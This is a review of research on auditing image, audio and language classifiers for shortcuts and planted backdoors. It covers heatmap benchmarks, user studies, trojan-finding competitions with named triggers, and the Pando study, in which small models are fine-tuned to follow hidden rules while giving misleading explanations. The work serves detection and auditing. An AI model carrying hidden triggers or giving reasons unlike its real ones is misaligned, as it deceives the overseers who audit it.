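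Grad-CAM was among the best methods in BAM but had the lowest average overlap in the table above. Target size probably explains much of the difference. On a ResNet with a 224 × 224 input, Grad-CAM's map starts as a 7 × 7 grid of squares, each 32 pixels wide. BAM's pasted objects are a third to a half the size of the scene and span several squares, whereas Lin and colleagues' smallest trigger is smaller than one square. The backdoor results are therefore more relevant to an engineer looking for a small hospital tag.

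### Backgrounds and human judges

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on a small network trained on images of birds against sky and dogs in bamboo forest. They compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal one that gives all the credit to the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, averaged over 190 images. The other two, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08, and random noise scored close to zero.

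Adebayo and colleagues also used a more lenient answer key, which weights the ideal heatmap by the heatmap for the same background without an animal. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the two that had failed came first and second. The researchers took these scores as evidence that the methods identify the background.

The lenient key is weak evidence for this because it partly compares a method with itself. An edge detector that ignored the network would score well, since it would draw nearly the same edges with and without the animal. Random noise is also too easy to beat because it lacks the structure of a photograph. A better comparison would be the same methods' scores on a network trained with varied backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues object that the network could also use the animal, so the ideal heatmap may itself be wrong.

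Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. The participants saw images, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal model** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
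| **Model that relies on the background** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Model trained on wrong labels** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the median participant rated the model that relied on the background no lower than the normal one. With the other two methods the ratings did fall, but some participants still recommended the model, even though most of them said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A model with a shortcut may give the right answer on every image a tester sees, so the tester would not have wrong predictions to go by.

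### Heatmaps for training images

A shortcut can affect a prediction by being absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to training images of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, and no heatmap of that image could have highlighted the missing square.

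Bacha and George look for the cause in the training images instead. Their method compares how a training image and a test image would each push the network's weights during training:

S = cos(∇θ L(training image), ∇θ L(test image))

Here L is the network's error on an image and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A high S means learning from the training image would also reduce the error on the test image, and a negative S means it would increase that error. Taking the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heatmap of the parts responsible. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image showed a sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

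They then ran a larger experiment on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. They put a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog images, trained a small network, and repeated this for 17 proportions of patched dogs from 0% to 100%. To measure how much the network relied on the patch, they added the patch to test images of ships. The network misclassified more of these ships as the patch became more common among the training dogs, but it still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one.

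At each proportion, Bacha and George took five images of patched ships and found the ten training images that most harmed each prediction. They measured what fraction of the top 10% of pixels in each heatmap fell inside the patch. For a random heatmap, this would be about the fraction of the image that the patch covers. The measured fraction rose as the patch became more common and the network relied on it more.

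A sound method should show this trend, but a poor one could too. When few dogs have the patch, many of the selected training images may not contain one, so their heatmaps have no patch to highlight. The figure could therefore rise just because more of the selected images contain a patch. One way to check would be to apply the method to the same patched images using a network trained without the patch.

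### Why a heatmap can miss a feature the model uses

Better scoring would resolve some of these doubts, but some methods have a deeper limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove results about methods that have two properties:

- A method is **complete** if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output on a baseline: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]. The baseline X may be one black image or a whole set of training images.
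- A method is **linear** if, whenever the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), feature j gets the attribution that it would get from fⱼ alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. In an invented example of what can go wrong, an image has a single pixel with brightness 0.8, and the baseline is black, or 0. Because the pixel is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be f(0.8) − f(0).

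Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then stays flat. The attribution is 1, even though slightly changing the pixel's brightness doesn't affect the output. Model B's output also rises from 0 to 1 at 0.4, but then falls steadily, passing through 0 at 0.8. Its attribution is 0, even though a slight change in brightness does affect the output. The attribution is wrong about both models because it depends on what happens between the pixel's present value and a distant baseline. The plain gradient is right about both, since it is zero for A and steep for B. Linearity extends the example to whole images, because in a model that treats each pixel separately, every pixel gets the attribution it would get alone.

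Bilodeau and colleagues consider any rule that uses only the attributions to decide whether a model responds to changes in a feature within a given range of its current value. They judge each rule by its lowest chance of detecting a response and its lowest chance of correctly reporting none, across all models in a class. Answering "yes" with probability q, without looking at the attributions, gives q for the first and 1 − q for the second, which add up to 1. If the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule can guarantee a higher total.

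The theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. A single black image or one suitable training image is enough to meet the baseline requirement. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to combine a given behaviour near the image with many different behaviours further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models, which most attribution methods explain correctly, do not.

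These results concern guarantees, so a complete and linear method may still work on a particular network. A user who knew more about the data or the training process might also rule out the troublesome models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, for a distribution of simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorems don't predict the benchmark rankings, since SHAP is complete and linear and did best in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

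The gradient is still reliable for very small changes to a feature. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model, many times if necessary. The spurious score is computed this way for a planted tag.

The choice of baseline can also make integrated gradients better or worse at finding a planted feature. With a black baseline, the method gives a black mark no credit, because its formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is the same X-ray without its hospital tag, all the credit goes to the tag, and by completeness it equals the change in output that the tag causes. However, an engineer who suspects the tag can get that number by running the model on both images.

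### Repairing the model

Finding a shortcut is useful mainly if someone can then remove the model's reliance on it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of doing this for image classifiers, with little training data and very strong shortcuts. Three of them use explanations:

- Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates minimally altered images that change the model's decision, and adds such images to the training data to break the correlation.
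- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it from every image's activations.
- RR-ClArC finds such a direction too, but retrains the model with a penalty for responding to it.

The other two don't use explanations. Group DRO trains the model to do better on whichever group of images it handles worst, and deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender also led the work that introduced that method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

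This result is little evidence in favour of heatmaps, because none of the three methods uses an ordinary heatmap to make the repair. Heatmaps were used earlier, to label which images contain the shortcut. Every method except counterfactual knowledge distillation needs such labels, and people rarely have them, so Delzer and Bender also tried labels from spectral relevance analysis, which sorts a model's heatmaps into clusters so that a person can look for one that reflects a shortcut. In a simple demonstration with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, the heatmaps formed two clear clusters, one for zeros that the model recognised by colour and one for zeros that it recognised by shape.

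The analysis worked poorly when the features were more complex or when very few images broke the link between shortcut and label. The shortage of such images also made it hard to choose settings for the repair methods. The validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images, so a model that still relied on the shortcut could look as good as one that no longer did.

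## Whether tools reveal a shortcut the user does not suspect

In most of the heatmap tests, researchers scored a tool against a feature whose position they knew. The engineer with the arthritis model lacks that knowledge and may not suspect the hospital tag at all. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around this situation. They conclude that the tools they tested can confirm a model's reliance on a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it but are ineffective if she doesn't, though their own figures are less clear-cut.

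### Heatmaps with and without the tag

The study used three tasks: judging development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling apart ten breeds of dog. For each task, Adebayo and colleagues had clean models and models that relied on a planted shortcut, and they had confirmed both kinds with the spurious score. They made heatmaps with four attribution methods and compared them in three ways:

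- **Known-signal detection** compares the tag-reliant model's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the two models' heatmaps for an image without the tag, which is all that some users will have. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's heatmap looks normal.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the clean model looks as if it relies on the tag.

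They also compared the clean model's heatmap for a tagged image with the ideal heatmap, which tests for false alarms more directly. All the scores use the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The average scores for the tag were:

| Task and method | Known-signal detection | Clean model against ideal heatmap | Cause for concern | False alarm |
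|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand:** gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| **Knee:** gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
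| **Dogs:** gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Adebayo and colleagues count known-signal detection as a success, but heatmaps from the clean models matched the ideal almost as well as those from the faulty models. Averaged over the 12 rows, the similarity was 0.68 for models that relied on the tag and 0.60 for models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal better for the clean model than for the faulty one. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted can therefore infer little about whether her model uses it.

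For three of the four methods, the faulty model's heatmaps for untagged images looked different from the clean model's. Their cause-for-concern scores lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly weak similarity on the study's own scale. These scores do little to support the study's claim that the methods give no sign of an unsuspected tag. Only guided backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for both models, and it scored high on everything, as a method would if it mostly traced edges.

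That difference might not warn anyone. Two clean models trained from different random starts will also give somewhat different heatmaps, so a score of 0.35 is hard to interpret without the score for such a pair. The study's tables don't include that score, although the researchers trained five models of each kind. The engineer would also need a clean model for comparison and would have to recognise the difference as a sign of trouble.

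A shortcut can be "unknown" because the user has no images containing it, or because the user has such images but doesn't suspect the shortcut. The cause-for-concern score assumes the first case. But shortcuts come from the training data, so X-rays from the same hospital would normally carry the tag, and the engineer could see it without suspecting it. The problem is then the same as in the first two columns, where the tool highlights the tag whether or not the model uses it.

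False-alarm scores are higher than cause-for-concern scores in 11 of the 12 rows. Adebayo and colleagues infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to alert a user who has only untagged images. But images with the same tag contain the same sharp-edged text, which would make any two heatmaps of them more alike, so the two scores aren't really comparable.

The methods did much worse at finding the background blur. Known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so even a user who suspected the blur would get little help. This result is less certain because the main blur table lists scores of 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays, while an appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 under a label that seems to describe the same comparison. For the tag, the appendix scores roughly agree with the main ones.

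### Concepts and training images

With TCAV, the user has to name the concept. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used the planted shortcuts as concepts, along with parts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. They tested whether the concept scores differed significantly between models.

TCAV detected the model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when they were among the concepts tested, but it missed the blur even when blur was included. When the researchers compared only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and clean models, so an engineer who tested only anatomy would have seen nothing wrong. Unlike heatmaps, TCAV didn't report the shortcuts in clean models.

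ACE is meant to spare users from naming concepts. It cuts images into segments and uses those as the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the segmentation would isolate the planted features. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

On tagged images, influence functions ranked more tagged training images at the top when the model relied on the tag, as they should. But to discover the shortcut this way, the user would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A standard quality measure for these rankings, the number of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, would also have misled the user, because it improved for the faulty models. This is probably because every tagged training image was in the same class, so a model that grouped images by tag also grouped them by class.

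### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on the same five-point scale as in their 2020 study. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in a control condition, only the model's predictions. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

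| | Not told: clean model | Not told: faulty model | Told: clean model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmoothGrad** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Predictions only** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The median rating for the faulty model fell below 3 only among people who had been warned and were using TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude that only TCAV worked, and only for people who had been warned.

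This depends on counting only outright rejection of the model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the clean one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The warning didn't widen the gap for either tool. With TCAV, it lowered the ratings of both models by a point, which looks more like general suspicion than better detection.

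Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so I​ wouldn't be surprised if the full distributions told a slightly different story.

The study also provides limited evidence about professionals, because only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Cardozo and colleagues replied to the study later in 2022. They objected that its similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared between tools, because heatmaps, concepts and training images each need a different measure of similarity. Their alternative, Explainer Divergence Scores, tests whether a machine can tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it:

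1. Train 100 models that rely on a planted shortcut and 100 clean ones, each from a different random start.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to predict from an explanation whether its model was faulty or clean.
3. Generate explanations from the other 30 models of each kind, using new images, and measure the classifier's accuracy. This accuracy is the score.

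Half the explanations come from each kind of model, so chance accuracy is 0.5. Because the test models are new, the classifier can't succeed by memorising individual networks.

The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error measured in bits would be

loss = 1 − D(explanations from faulty models, explanations from clean models)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If the two sets of explanations are indistinguishable, D is 0 and the loss is one bit, the same as for a coin flip. If they never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is 0. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

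They first tried the score on artificial heatmaps whose quality they controlled, for networks that told hearts from ovals with a stripe as the shortcut:

| Artificial heatmap | Explainer Divergence Score | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal** | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| **Noisy** | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| **Purely random** | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 |

A purely random heatmap scored 0.965 on the older detection measure, almost as high as a perfect one. The new score put it at chance. (The ideal heatmap doesn't reach 1 because both kinds of model use the shape when they see an unstriped image from the other class, which leaves the classifier guessing.)

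This doesn't mean that noise would have matched the scores in the 2022 study. Adebayo and colleagues reported similarities close to zero for pairs of random images, so the measure must depend heavily on the images or the settings. Anyone using it needs to score a random heatmap on the same images with the same settings.

Cardozo and colleagues then tested three real tools on two sets of computer-generated shapes. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe, or random noise over the whole image.

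| | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| **Influential training images** | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| **Concept extraction** | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

Every score is above chance, but the ranking of the tools depends on the dataset. Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the classifier identified the faulty models at least 98% of the time from heatmaps of images that had no planted mark and came from a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would give the faulty models away.

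### Information that people cannot see

If explanations contain this information, better software might extract it for the user. But the engineer couldn't use this classifier. It learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it was later tested on, so somebody had to know about the shortcut to train it. A fairer test of an unsuspected shortcut would train the classifier on models that rely on the square and test it on models that rely on the stripe.

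It is also unclear what the classifier detects. On unmarked images from the other class, an ideal heatmap would contain no information the classifier could use, yet the classifier succeeds there with real heatmaps. The network may respond to the absence of a square in the corner, in which case the heatmap correctly gives the corner some credit. Or training on altered images may change the network's gradients in ways unrelated to the shortcut. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding a third group of models, trained on images where the square appears equally often in every class and so doesn't help predict the class.

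Even a reliable classifier would only show that something is wrong with the model, and the engineer would still have to find the tag. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, found a similar limitation when they compared visualisations of normal and abnormally trained models. The methods detected models with starkly abnormal behaviour, but they struggled with subtler cases and often failed to identify which inputs caused the behaviour, such as images containing a spurious cue.

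### Finding a trigger without any examples of it

Another approach is to have the tool construct the suspicious feature, so that the user doesn't need an image that contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans, another name for backdoors, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

- Four **patch** trojans respond to a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
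- Four **style** trojans respond to a change in the texture of the whole image, such as making it look like elephant skin.
- Four **natural-feature** trojans respond to an ordinary object in the scene. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural features worked on 31% to 43%. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of the patches so the network couldn't just learn to detect sharp edges.

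Casper and colleagues began with 16 attribution tools and gave them an advantage by supplying images that contained the patches. They measured how well each heatmap correlated with the patch's true position, and used a simple edge detector, which ignores the network, as the baseline. Only occlusion beat the baseline consistently, though five other tools were modestly better than it on average. Occlusion had done comparatively poorly in the backdoor tests by Lin and colleagues, but Casper and colleagues used larger patches, 64 pixels across, and warn that occlusion struggles with small features.

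They then tested seven existing tools that construct images, and two new ones:

- **Feature visualisation** builds an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Casper and colleagues used four versions, with two ways of generating the image and either the output neuron for the target class or neurons inside the network.
- **TABOR** tries to reconstruct a trigger while keeping it small and simple.
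- **Adversarial patches** are patterns optimised to push any image they are pasted into towards the target class.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries** do the same through an image generator, so the patch looks more like a real object. One of the new tools retrains the generator to produce many such patches.
- **SNAFUE**, the other new tool, searches about 265,000 natural images for ones that affect the network in the same way as those patches.

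For each trojan, people saw ten images from a tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people judged each tool, and another 100 saw the images from all nine together. Averaging the published success rates by type of trojan gives:

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TABOR** | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
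| **Feature visualisation, Fourier, inner neurons** | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| **Feature visualisation, Fourier, output neuron** | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| **Feature visualisation, pattern network, inner neurons** | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| **Feature visualisation, pattern network, output neuron** | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| **Adversarial patches** | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| **Robust adversaries, original** | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
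| **Robust adversaries, retrained generator** | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| **SNAFUE** | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| **All nine together** | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single tool helped people identify 47% of the triggers. Showing them the output of all the tools raised that to 49%, which isn't a statistically significant improvement. Casper had also led the work that introduced the best tool. People identified natural-feature triggers most easily, even though those trojans had the weakest effect on the network, so a tool's success doesn't depend only on how strongly the network responds to the trigger. Recognisable objects may be easier to identify from a distorted picture.

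Some results were far below chance. The retrained generator helped everyone identify the sandwich, but only 1% identified the fork, compared with about 12% expected from guessing. Its pictures must have led people to a wrong answer. With all nine tools together, people did worse than chance on the style trojans. A user who isn't choosing from a list would have no way of knowing she had been misled.

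The test is also easier than the engineer's problem because the tools were given the class to investigate and one of the eight options was always correct. The benchmark had no clean network and no "nothing is wrong" option, so it measures detection rates but not false-alarm rates.

Casper and colleagues tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was at most 0.21 for any tool, so they recommend keeping human judges.

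### The competition

The researchers then invited others to beat the 49% record. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes the task as a basic sanity check, since real bugs won't all resemble trojans. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator.

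A second challenge came closer to having entrants look for something they did not suspect. The network contained four more natural-feature trojans, whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants had no list of options, and the rules published by MIT CSAIL in *Challenges and Prizes* allowed each of them one guess per trojan. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

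| Entry | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|
| **Yun and colleagues: improved generator** | 4 of 4 |
| **Nicolson: TextCAVs** | 4 of 4 |
| **Moore and colleagues: reconstruction refined by an image generator** | 3 of 4 |
| **Tagade and Rumbelow: prototype generation** | 3 of 4 |
| **Nguyen: SNAFUE** | 1 of 4 |

Both entries that found all four trojans compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson used TextCAVs, a concept activation method that needs only a concept's name instead of example images. He prompted a language model for concepts related to the ImageNet classes, then ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each than an ordinary pretrained network was. Yun's team compared the two networks' predictions.

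For the trojan that makes the network answer "punching bag", Nguyen wrongly guessed boxing gloves. A clean network probably associates boxing gloves with punching bags too, so comparing the two networks would have moved that guess down the list. The engineer could make the same comparison if her model was fine-tuned from a public one that doesn't have the same shortcut.

Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now find patch and natural-feature trojans with at least some tools, while style trojans are still hard to find. But the entrants knew that each secret trojan existed, what type it was and which class it produced.

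### Newer tools

More recent work has tried to remove the need to name the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) says that any practical auditing method should work without predefined concepts or hand-marked shortcut regions.

*DEXTER* (2025) generates images and written explanations of the features a classifier uses to recognize each class. For "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. In a study of 100 people, participants judged how well the generated images matched the features the classifier attended to. This is useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't test whether people would find a planted shortcut that nobody mentioned.

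In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) come closer to the two-by-two design. They trained audio classifiers on data with and without a deliberate correlation, such as laughter occurring together with applause. Their method finds the moments in each recording that mattered to the classifier and looks for sounds that recur across many of them, and a person then checks the resulting list. The researchers report that this reliably uncovered the learned shortcuts, including a model's use of laughter to predict applause. The person doesn't need to think of laughter beforehand but must recognise that it shouldn't count as evidence of applause.

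## Rules and behaviours planted in language models

A planted word is easier to check for than a mark in an image. Text is made up of separate words, so an attribution method can rank them all and researchers can check whether the planted one comes first. Researchers can also plant rules and behaviours in language models that a heatmap couldn't outline, such as a decision rule with several conditions or a habit of flattering the user. But anyone can question a language model directly, so a tool for examining its internals is useful only if it reveals more than questioning does.

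### Ranking the words in a text

After confirming that their classifiers of film reviews and Wikipedia comments relied on the planted tokens, Bastings and colleagues ran attribution methods on texts containing those tokens and scored the rankings in two ways:

- **Precision** is the share of the top k places that go to planted tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut (one or two).
- **Mean rank** is how far down the ranking a user has to read, on average, to reach all of them.

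If a text contains a two-token shortcut and a method ranks those tokens 1st and 40th, the method's precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 40.

A network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list, and researchers have to reduce it to one score. One option is the list's length as a vector, which is never negative. Another is the average of its entries. A third, gradient times input, multiplies each entry by the matching entry in the token's list and adds the results.

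Bastings and colleagues tried these options, along with integrated gradients and LIME, on BERT and an LSTM. BERT is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, and an LSTM is an older design that reads a text token by token. The table gives the range of precision across three datasets, using the best baseline for integrated gradients on each network. In the LSTM tests, a random ranking never scored above 0.10.

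| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient, length** | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| **Gradient, average** | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.45 |
| **Gradient times input** | 1.00 | 0.35 to 0.92 | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.31 to 0.58 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.47 to 0.71 |
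| **LIME** | 1.00 | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.88 |

Gradient length identified shortcut tokens almost perfectly on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. Success on single-token shortcuts also poorly predicted success on two-token shortcuts. On long film reviews, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the label depended on a token and its context.

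The published figures suggest that when gradient times input failed on BERT, it gave the planted token a strong score with the wrong sign. In the long reviews, it ranked the single planted token first 59% of the time, yet the token's mean rank was 106, so its average rank in the other 41% of reviews must have been about 257. A random ranking averaged 120 in the LSTM tests, which implies reviews of roughly 240 tokens, so 257 is close to the bottom of the list. The length of the gradient can't fail this way because it ignores the sign, although other researchers had considered it unsuitable for that reason.

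Small choices can determine whether a method looks useful. For example, Bastings and colleagues think another team identified single-token shortcuts in BERT only 12 to 13% of the time because it averaged the gradient's entries.

These results measure only how well each method detects planted tokens that a model relies on. Every scored model relied on the tokens and every test text contained them, so a method that ranked any unfamiliar token first would have scored perfectly. The researchers had also trained clean classifiers on the original data. Running the attribution methods on those would show how often each method highlights the planted tokens when the model doesn't rely on them.

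### Patterns in the data that the model ignores

When nobody has planted a shortcut, researchers often search the training data for words that predict the label, but a model trained on that data may not use them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tries to separate the patterns a model uses from those it ignores. In its main task, a classifier reads two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

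1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A language model makes small edits to texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
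4. The researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label changes. If it falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, they conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

This is similar to the spurious score in reverse, because it removes a feature instead of adding one. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a related model that was pretrained more thoroughly, used six. Neither model used one of the strongest patterns, which raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data. In that pattern, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no".

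Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews, where they expected it to find nothing. Words that express an opinion predict the label in these reviews because they are what the task is about. None of the five testable patterns in one dataset, or the eight in another, met the criteria for counting as used by the classifier.

This is a weaker negative control than a clean model, because a sentiment classifier is unlikely to ignore such words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an edit might replace "dull" with "tedious" and leave the prediction unchanged. The null result shows that the classifier doesn't depend on particular wordings. The result comes from one training run of BERT on each dataset.

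The edits can also exaggerate a pattern's effect. When several patterns occur in the same text, the procedure removes them together, so part of the change attributed to one pattern may be due to another.

### Why a tool has to beat plain questioning

An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder to find a rule planted in a language model might have found it just as easily by asking the model to explain its answers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and prove a limit on how much a tool can add.

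Take the best possible predictor of a model's answers, given some of its past answers and any explanation it offers. Compare it with the best possible predictor that also has the tool's output. Then

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer, beyond everything the first predictor already has. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) If the explanation gives the whole rule away, I is zero and no tool can help, however well it reads the network. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats.

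Pando therefore controls what a model's explanations reveal. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or flagging a policy violation. Each case has ten fields, such as a car's brand, condition and price. Each copy follows its own random decision tree, which uses one to four of these fields. In an invented example, a two-field tree gives "yes" for used cars under $20,000 and new cars under $40,000.

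The copies fall into three equal groups:

- **Faithful explanations:** the model learns to follow its answer with the true reasons.
- **No explanations:** the model learns only to answer yes or no.
- **Misleading explanations:** the model learns to give the correct answer with reasons taken from a different tree, which shares no fields with the real one.

Zhong and colleagues kept only copies that followed their planted rule in more than 95% of validation cases. For each copy, an auditor made up of two language models receives the copy's answers to ten cases and predicts its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it infers from the ten examples and the output of one tool, then GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the new cases. Only the tool output changes between comparisons.

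The tools include the plain gradient and sparse autoencoders, plus several others:

- **Relevance patching** also scores the input words, but it modifies the rules for passing the calculation backwards through the network.
- The **logit lens** translates the activations at intermediate layers into the words the model would produce from them.
- **Circuit tracing** draws a graph of how learned features influence one another and the output.
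- An **elicited explanation** needs no access to the network. The auditor starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets it continue.

### What the tools added

The first three columns below give the percentage of new cases that the auditor predicted correctly. The last column gives the field F1 score, which compares the fields named in the auditor's rule with those in the planted rule. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the auditor's fields that are in the planted rule and R is the share of the planted rule's fields that the auditor named.

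| What the auditor had besides ten examples | Accuracy: no explanations | Accuracy: faithful | Accuracy: misleading | Field F1: no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| **Elicited explanation** | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| **Relevance patching** | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| **Gradient** | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
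| **Logit lens** | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| **Circuit tracing** | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

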